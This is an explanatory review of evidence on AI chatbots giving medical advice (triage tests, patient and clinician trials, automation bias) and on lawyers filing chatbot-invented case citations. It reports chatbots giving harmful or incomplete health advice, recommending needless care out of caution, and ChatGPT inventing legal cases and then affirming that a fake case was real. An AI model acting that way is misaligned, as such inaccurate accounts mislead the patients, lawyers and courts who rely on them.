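Risk depended mainly on the subject. Conversations about general health were high-risk in 8% to 12% of cases, those about symptoms in 33% to 40%, and those about managing a condition in 40% to 48%. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them. For example, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease, and recommended diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia. In 56 conversations it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. Since a missing referral can be dangerous even if nothing ChatGPT said was false, the finding that one in five conversations is high-risk does not mean that one in five contains a wrong answer.

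The researcher could name a specific fault in all 128 conversations, which suggests that Gemini rarely raised a false alarm. But the researcher did not check the conversations that Gemini had rated safe, so nobody knows how many risky answers it missed. The sample was also limited to volunteers, mostly young, who had agreed to hand over their entire ChatGPT history. People with the most sensitive health problems may well have refused.

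The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points once Gemini had the user's history, and from 29.3% to 44.9% overall. This finding is based on 427 users' 5,657 conversations, which were already riskier than average.

Part of this rise could come from the instructions. In the second round, the researchers told Gemini to look for ways the user's circumstances might make the advice unsafe, and let it deduct a point for very vulnerable users. They reply that Gemini's separate ratings for the likelihood and severity of harm also got worse, although their scoring rules had not changed. This is a reasonable defence, but Gemini had already gone through the user's vulnerabilities when it gave those ratings. Rating the same answers with a different user's history would have shown how much of the rise came from the instructions alone.

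### Whether newer models are safer

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk answers was higher with GPT-5.1 than with GPT-3.5, an earlier ChatGPT model. It rose from 10.9% to 28.9% in India, from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil, from 4.6% to 30.4% in Nigeria and from 22.2% to 37.1% in Pakistan. The smaller "mini" models did worse than the full versions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate in every country, and a version of that model appears in the log from the ChatGPT Health test.

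Changes in what people ask probably don't explain the whole rise. The models ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for topic and country. For the 240 people who asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 health questions, Gemini flagged 19.0% of their conversations with GPT-5 and 27.8% of those with GPT-5.1.

However, the scoring method may exaggerate the trend. Each conversation is scored by its worst answer, so a long one has more chances to count as high-risk than a short one. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep people talking for longer. If so, a newer model could look riskier even if each of its answers were as safe as an older model's.

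The rise also stops at GPT-5.1. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as an improvement only in India and Nigeria, but the rates it reports for GPT-5.2 are lower than for GPT-5.1 in all four countries, at 13.8% in India, 10.0% in Nigeria, 29.7% in Brazil and 23.7% in Pakistan. These rates come from only 30 to 282 conversations per country, so the improvement is uncertain. The data end in February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

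The psychiatric study allows a more controlled comparison, because every model received the same cases. In four families of models, the newer version's overall accuracy changed by −5.4, +25.0, −2.7 and +6.8 percentage points, and its ability to recognise emergencies changed by +7.1, −3.6, 0 and +4.2 points. Newer models were therefore not reliably safer or more dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's more modest claim, that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, is fair for the period up to GPT-5.1, but their data do not show that the upgrades made its advice more dangerous.

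### Treatment questions and medical evidence

Doctors ask chatbots about treatment as well as how urgent a case is. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, tested AI systems on 100 cases drawn from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at an academic hospital. Such questions are often incomplete and contain distracting details. Board-certified physicians rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. The study counted an error when an AI system recommended a harmful action or left out an appropriate one.

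In tests run in 2026, AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a doctor would overlook by only checking the chatbot's recommendations for mistakes. The researchers estimated that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any system in the main comparison. Four clinical tools that retrieve medical literature did best as a group, ahead of the leading general-purpose models.

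A chatbot can also give a reasonable answer while leaving out much of the relevant research. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took questions from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and assesses the trials on a medical question. They put these questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the roles of a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and repeated each prompt four times. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies the Cochrane experts included.

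| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Share of Cochrane's included studies found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% |

The chatbots found slightly more of the trials when the user claimed to be a researcher (42.8%) than a patient (36.1%). They also favoured large trials. Each time a trial's size doubled, the odds that at least one answer would cite it rose by about 50%. Large trials usually give more precise results, but favouring them could leave out the only evidence on a small group of patients.

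Invented references were rare. The researchers couldn't trace 23 of the more than 7,600 citations to any real publication, and all 23 came from Claude. Another 3.0% of the citations had mistakes in details such as the author or year but still led to a real study. The researchers cite a 2024 study in which older chatbots invented between 28.6% and 91.4% of their references.

Liu and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots' conclusions were correct, so the share of studies the chatbots missed (60%) does not show how wrong their answers were. The chatbots were also told not to use systematic reviews, which are what a doctor in a hurry should read. The study's results matter most to someone who treats a chatbot's list of studies as complete.

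### Why the rates differ

The studies count different things as errors, so a higher rate in one does not mean that its chatbots were worse.

| Study | Cases | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Two emergencies, 64 responses | Anything less urgent than the emergency department | 52% |
| Jia and colleagues | The same | The same | 12.5% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 28 psychiatric emergencies, 415 responses | Anything less urgent than immediate assessment | 5.5% |
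| Wu and colleagues | 100 questions to specialists | A potentially severe mistake or omission | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 15,555 real conversations | A worst answer that Gemini rated 3 or below out of 7 | 21% to 26% |

Error rates vary partly because some cases are harder than others. ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke but usually missed an asthma attack that was dangerous because of how it was developing. The same product would have had a much lower error rate on a test with more strokes and fewer asthma attacks.

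In the psychiatric study, the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to recommend overly urgent care most often. The chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order but differed in how serious a case had to be before they called it an emergency. A developer could reduce missed emergencies by making a chatbot more cautious, but this would send more people to hospital unnecessarily. A test that reports only one kind of error can't show whether a chatbot is better at judging urgency or just more cautious.

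Adding laboratory results and vital signs raised ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because it stopped sending healthy people to the doctor. It did not get better at recognising emergencies. Most patients at home have no such results to enter.

### Clinicians' own errors

Clinicians also make triage errors, so a chatbot's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with. The 52% figure lacks that comparison because Ramaswamy and colleagues measured ChatGPT Health against an agreed standard, not against other doctors reading the same message.

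In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ten physicians with five models at deciding whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. The physicians were right 90.5% of the time and GPT-4o, the best model overall, 91.7%. Three physicians set the correct answers by majority vote, so the comparison somewhat favored physicians.

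The researchers then changed how the patients expressed themselves. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the descriptions were more emotional or colloquial. Some rewrites might have changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. On these cases, average accuracy across all the changes rose by 0.8 points for the physicians and fell by 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. All five models are old by now, so their results will probably become outdated sooner than the physicians'.

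*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage by nurses and two chatbots with physicians' decisions for about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o assigned the correct level of urgency to 76.1% of the children, nurses to 53.1% and Grok 3 to 47.0%. Triage scales have several levels, and a difference of one level counts as an error even when both choices are safe, so the nurses' score doesn't mean that they sent nearly half of the children to the wrong place.

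Clinicians also disagree among themselves. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric vignettes, any two of them chose the same level for a patient 63.1% of the time on average. They disagreed most about the intermediate cases, which were also the hardest for the chatbots. Some of the chatbot answers counted as errors in those cases are probably ones a competent clinician would also have given.

The comparison most favourable to current AI comes from Wu and colleagues, who gave the specialist questions to 101 practising generalist physicians in the United States. Physicians who could use AI scored higher than those who could not, but lower than many AI systems working alone. The best models were therefore better than typical generalists at writing a safe and complete plan for these cases.

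This result is strong evidence that a chatbot's advice is not always worse than a doctor's, but the task suited the chatbots. The cases came from questions that generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist, and the score penalised omissions, which favours a system that can write a thorough plan in seconds. The physicians also had to work from a written record, whereas in a clinic they could have examined the patient, asked another question, or called the specialist.

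## What happens when patients and clinicians rely on the answers

A person can consult an accurate chatbot and still make a bad decision. The user may leave out an important symptom, or the chatbot may list the right diagnosis beside two wrong ones and leave the user to choose. Some people accept a wrong answer they had good reason to doubt, and others ignore a right one. A test that gives a model a complete written case and marks its reply doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

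### Patients deciding where to seek care

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering in each scenario. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*.

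Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

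| Share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Part of the problem was what people typed. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt the model to bring up anything else.

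Participants also had trouble telling which of the chatbot's suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency line.

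The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably somewhat overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants gave short ones. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups were people answering the same questions. None of them was ill, though, and a frightened patient might read the answer either more or less carefully than they did.

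The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and OpenAI had released several generations of models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit, and their results give some reason for doubt. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20% in the trial. Language models playing patients also did better than real people, and their results barely predicted how real people would do. A company that tested its chatbot only in these ways could miss the problem entirely. Still, a newer model that asked better questions might recover much of the missing information, and this trial can't settle whether today's chatbots do.

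### Patients who ask a chatbot before seeing the doctor

Many patients use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment, not to replace it. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effects at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, the booking system randomly offered half of them a free chatbot, which a startup had built on a widely used general-purpose model. The analysis covered 11,666 completed visits. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access.

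In the conversations, the chatbot added a caution in 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of mentions. Patients rarely asked about drugs or tests, so the chatbot was usually the first to raise them.

Doctors' decisions then shifted the same way. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from typically about 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. These figures include the large majority who never opened the link. Among patients who used the chatbot, Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by 27 points and tests rose by 16 points. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere.

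The researchers attribute the chatbot's tendency to suggest tests rather than drugs to developers' fear of liability. A recommended drug can injure someone and lead to a lawsuit, while the developer doesn't pay for an unnecessary test. That is plausible, but a careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also suggest a test before a drug. To support their view, the researchers gave the same patient messages to six well-known models. All six recommended tests freely, but the share of medication mentions without a caution ranged from 10% to 56%, which looks more like a difference in design than in medical evidence.

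Whether the patients were better off is unclear. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions would probably have been unnecessary, but nobody checked which. Total spending did not change significantly. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

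Relations with doctors became a little worse, at least from the patients' side. Of those offered the chatbot, 83.3% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% of the others, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer in the chatbot group, so these differences are less reliable than the prescribing results. Hospital records show no difference in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. The doctors did not know about the experiment. Of those whose patients had access to the chatbot, 24.8% said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of the rest, but they also reported lower adherence.

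Google's researchers have had more encouraging results with chatbots that lead the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, October 2026) covers 802 American adults who prepared for a medical visit in the Google Health app. Some used a chatbot that followed set steps. It asked about the reason for the visit, explained what to expect, answered questions and listed topics to raise. The others used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only brief instructions.

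After the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others, and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 67.1%. Clinicians who did not know the study's design reviewed 272 of the conversations. They rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the others. Their safety ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

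This is good evidence that the structure helped, and it fits what Bean and colleagues observed about people not knowing what to type. However, everyone in the study used AI, so it didn't test whether patients prepare better with a chatbot than with pen and paper. It also provides little evidence about the visit itself, because only 59 follow-up responses came from people who had seen a clinician within two weeks. Patients' ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient can feel well prepared after a mediocre one. Google funded the study, and the participants, who all used its health app, were probably more comfortable with technology than most patients.

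A smaller Google study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), had 100 patients at a Boston practice describe their problem to AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions, summarised what it had learned so that the patient could correct it, and only then offered possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

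The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's record eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans about equally safe, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost less. The study had no comparison group. It also had two safeguards that patients using ChatGPT on their own lack, because clinic staff ruled out emergencies before the chat and the supervising physician corrected any errors with the patient straight after it.

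### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromism, or bromide poisoning, after consulting ChatGPT. He had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked the chatbot about removing chloride from his diet. He then replaced salt with sodium bromide that he bought online. After three months he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. He left hospital after three weeks. Doctors often saw bromism in the early 20th century, when people took bromide as a sedative.

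ChatGPT's role in this case is less certain than many headlines implied because, according to The Jerusalem Post, the doctors never saw the conversation. The man told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", as quoted in Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health*. If that qualification was in ChatGPT's answer, it should have stopped him.

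The doctors also asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride. According to a passage of their paper quoted by Soap Central, the reply named bromide and mentioned that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, as a pharmacist probably would have. OpenAI responded to questions about the case by pointing to its terms of service, under which ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosing or treating health conditions. This is a weak answer because the man was changing his diet and may not have thought of his question as a medical one.

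This case shows that a statement can be reasonable as chemistry but dangerous as dietary advice. A single case can't show how often such injuries happen.

### Doctors and wrong advice

The best-known trial did not find that doctors with a chatbot do better than either alone, even though doctors have the training to reject bad suggestions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to a later review, Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it left much of its useful advice unused.

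Doctors can also trust a chatbot too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A doctor may prescribe a drug because the chatbot recommended it, despite an allergy in the notes, or may fail to order a test because the chatbot didn't mention it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. Omissions deserve particular attention because Wu and colleagues found that AI systems' own severe errors are mostly omissions.

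Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured the effect in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given error-free recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

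The physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those cases.

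The trial had no group working without AI. It shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice, because physicians working alone might have scored below 73.3%. Half of the cases contained a serious planted error, far more than a doctor would normally meet. Because all 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour training, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

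*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested whether a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o helped doctors diagnose difficult conditions. In this Spanish simulation, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and saw live suggestions from the assistant in some of them. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' first three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

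The researchers also ran the assistant, hidden from doctors, in the consultations without AI to check how often doctors made the same mistake unprompted. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% if not. Much of the apparent blind trust may therefore be doctors and the assistant making the same mistake because the symptoms were misleading. The 17-point difference could be automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. The benefit should also be read with caution, because doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, although they would in a real clinic, and at least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

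Showing doctors the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably prevent them from trusting wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase that trust. It also finds that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. People are also most tempted to use a chatbot in these situations. Sánchez suggests that doctors list their own diagnoses before consulting the AI and treat its answer as one more piece of evidence. This is sensible and takes little effort, but Sánchez has no trial to support it.

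### How accurate advice has to be

A doctor can benefit from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that correct advice raises the chance of a right decision by *g* percentage points compared with no advice, and that wrong advice lowers it by *l* points. If a share *p* of the advice is wrong, the average change is:

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *l*

This is above zero only when *p* is below *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*). For example, if *g* is 10 and *l* is 20, the limit is 10 ÷ 30, so the advice helps when it is wrong less than a third of the time. At an error rate of 10%, the doctor gains 9 points from correct advice and loses 2 from wrong advice, for a net gain of 7. At 50%, the rate that Qazi and colleagues built into their flawed set, the doctor would lose a net 5 points.

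| Gain from correct advice (illustrative) | Loss from wrong advice (illustrative) | Advice helps if its error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 20 points | 33% |
| 10 points | 40 points | 20% |
| 2 points | 40 points | 5% |

The last row resembles an expert's position. A specialist who would be right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points from correct advice but can lose much more from incorrect advice, so a chatbot that makes a junior doctor more accurate may make a senior one less accurate. Someone who always follows the advice benefits only if the chatbot is wrong less often than that person would be alone.

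Both quantities also depend on behaviour. A doctor who checks doses against a reference book reduces *l*, which makes a higher chatbot error rate acceptable. For patients, the problem may be a low *g*. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models usually named a relevant condition when given the full facts, but participants who used them gained nothing on average. A more accurate model won't help people much if they can't use correct advice.

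The formula simplifies real decisions by counting an unnecessary appointment and a missed heart attack as equally bad. It also assumes that errors are spread evenly across cases, when a model probably fails most often on difficult ones, where the doctor is also least able to notice. Still, an experiment has shown the pattern it assumes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

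### Trials in working clinics

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Penda uses AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes during the visit. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave.

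Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said AI Consult prompted her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

A larger trial then measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, which is not a significant difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports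 better notes and clinical decisions.

The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm, because only about 200 of the patients had a treatment failure. Its 14-day measure would also miss any later benefit. For example, the tool might improve a child's prospects by leading a clinician to find a heart defect that needs surgery months later.

A study in Nigeria raises the possibility that better notes do not mean better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two clinics in the city of Kano. At each visit, a worker saw the patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan, and afterwards compared the two without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but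 because of a software error, the order of the plans was properly random in only 491.

The health workers liked the comments and acted on them, changing their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. University doctors who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The model's comments led workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add anaemia and urinary infection tests that were negative. The workers did not detect significantly more disease.

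The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Many policies rely on a human reviewer to filter out a chatbot's mistakes, but review by these workers did little to achieve that. The workers had a three-year diploma and were seeing many patients they would normally have referred to a physician, so a fully trained doctor might have chosen better.

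Abaluck and colleagues also point out that the earlier Kenyan study judged care from the records. A reviewer who has only the notes can't see a symptom the clinician didn't record, and a language model is very good at making notes look complete. The reductions of 16% and 13% may be real, but evidence from on-site examinations would be more convincing.

### Loss of skill

Even if a tool improves doctors' decisions, using it every day may make them worse at working without it. The most cited figure comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, one study found that doctors detected adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, a change in the patients or the workload could explain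 part of the fall.

The same kind of tool has a well-established benefit while it is switched on. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which it raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Doctors at a clinic could lose some unaided skill and still find more adenomas overall, provided that the tool is always available and they notice what it misses.

Colonoscopy tools mark suspicious spots on a video, a narrower task than talking through a diagnosis, so these numbers may not apply to chatbots. None of the nine main studies Sánchez appraised measured doctors' unaided reasoning before and after months of chatbot use.

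Trainees, by contrast, might never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, warns that convenient, fluent answers may discourage beginners from working out their own list of possible diagnoses, although it bases this warning largely on opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve trainees' immediate performance. If the German trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues had used AI from the start of their training, a before-and-after study like the one in colonoscopy would find no decline, because there would be no earlier unaided performance for comparison.

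## Invented citations and other errors in law, consulting and government

Cases of professionals presenting a chatbot's inventions as fact are best documented in law, because lawyers file their work in court, where the other side has every reason to look for faults and a judge may describe what happened in a public ruling. A doctor who relies on a chatbot's wrong answer usually leaves little public trace of it. The legal record doesn't show how often professionals make these errors.

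### From the prompt to the sanction

The first well-known case was Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca in New York. Mata alleged that a metal serving cart had hit and injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. As Judge Kevin Castel recounted in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the lawyer asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, then asked for cases to support the argument.

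The second request assumed that such cases existed, much as a doctor's question about a nonexistent blood protein assumes that the protein exists. Case citations also follow a strict pattern of two parties, a court, a volume, a page and a year, which a language model can easily imitate. ChatGPT produced fake cases, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". The lawyers did not look the cases up in a legal database and filed a brief citing at least six that did not exist.

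Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the court ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. They submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated, which contained more false citations, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of rulings on AI-generated errors kept by HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin. One of Mata's lawyers had checked one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and had received the answer that it was.

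Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed a fake opinion. He punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases, and then for what the Louisiana Law Blog (2023) summarises as weeks of standing by them, giving the court false information and changing the explanation. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

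Later American courts have also treated the cover-up as worse than the original mistake. Vaquill, which sells legal data, compared several of their orders.

| Case | Sanction | What counted against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (June 2023) | $5,000 | False and misleading statements after the problem came up |
| *People v. Crabill* (November 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, of which 90 days served | Knew before the hearing, kept quiet, then blamed an intern |
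| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (December 2025 and March 2026) | $110,204 | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) | $2,500 | Not forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the errors |

Some lawyers fail to check their citations even after a court has caught them. In June 2026, Masnick described in *ai hallucinations* how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected version that cited more fake cases.

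### The duty to check

English judges set out the lawyer's duty most fully in a housing dispute. Frederick Ayinde asked the High Court to review how Haringey council in London handled his request for housing, and his barrister's written argument cited five cases that don't exist. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre that hired her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

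Nobody has established where the five cases came from, though Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that suspicion fell on AI. Two senior judges then held a second hearing to decide whether to begin contempt proceedings. The barrister denied using a chatbot, though she accepted that she might have read AI summaries in search results. In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the judges concluded that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would have justified contempt proceedings, but the judges chose not to begin them, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator.

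In the companion case, a man suing a Qatari bank had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 cases they cited, 18 did not exist.

The judges decided both cases under lawyers' existing duty not to mislead the court. That duty requires lawyers to check research against an authoritative source before relying on it, whether it came from a chatbot, a client, a trainee or an internet search. The solicitor could not defend himself by saying he had never used a chatbot. The judges also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, because warnings and guidance alone had not worked.

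### What the database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. The most detailed breakdown is Vaquill's, from 12 October, when the database had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American.

| US entries on 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
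| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year from 2023 to 2026 | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |

Most of the American entries in Charlotin's database concern people without a lawyer, many of whom presumably couldn't afford one. Only about a fifth of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, and some entries involve no more than a warning, so the total is not a count of lawyers sanctioned for citing fake cases. Charlotin includes a ruling if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and he also includes a few in which nobody confirmed that AI was used.

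The database also contains little information about which products cause the errors. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT could appear most often just because more lawyers use it.

The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI or how many false citations escape notice. Suppose that 2,000 filings in one year contain fake cases and courts notice a quarter of them. The next year, 1,000 filings contain fake cases, but judges have become more suspicious and notice half. The database would record 500 cases in both years, although the number of filings with fake cases had halved.

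The same caution applies to the recent decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, which still had weeks left. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models. That seems plausible, since nothing suggests that courts have become less alert. But Charlotin often learns of a ruling some time after a court issues it, so the recent counts may rise, and a ruling in 2026 may concern a brief from 2025.

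Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. His view is more persuasive because he has developed software that checks references and would gain from more alarm. Hallucinations may still be a major problem for an individual client who had a good argument but lost because the lawyer filed a bad one.

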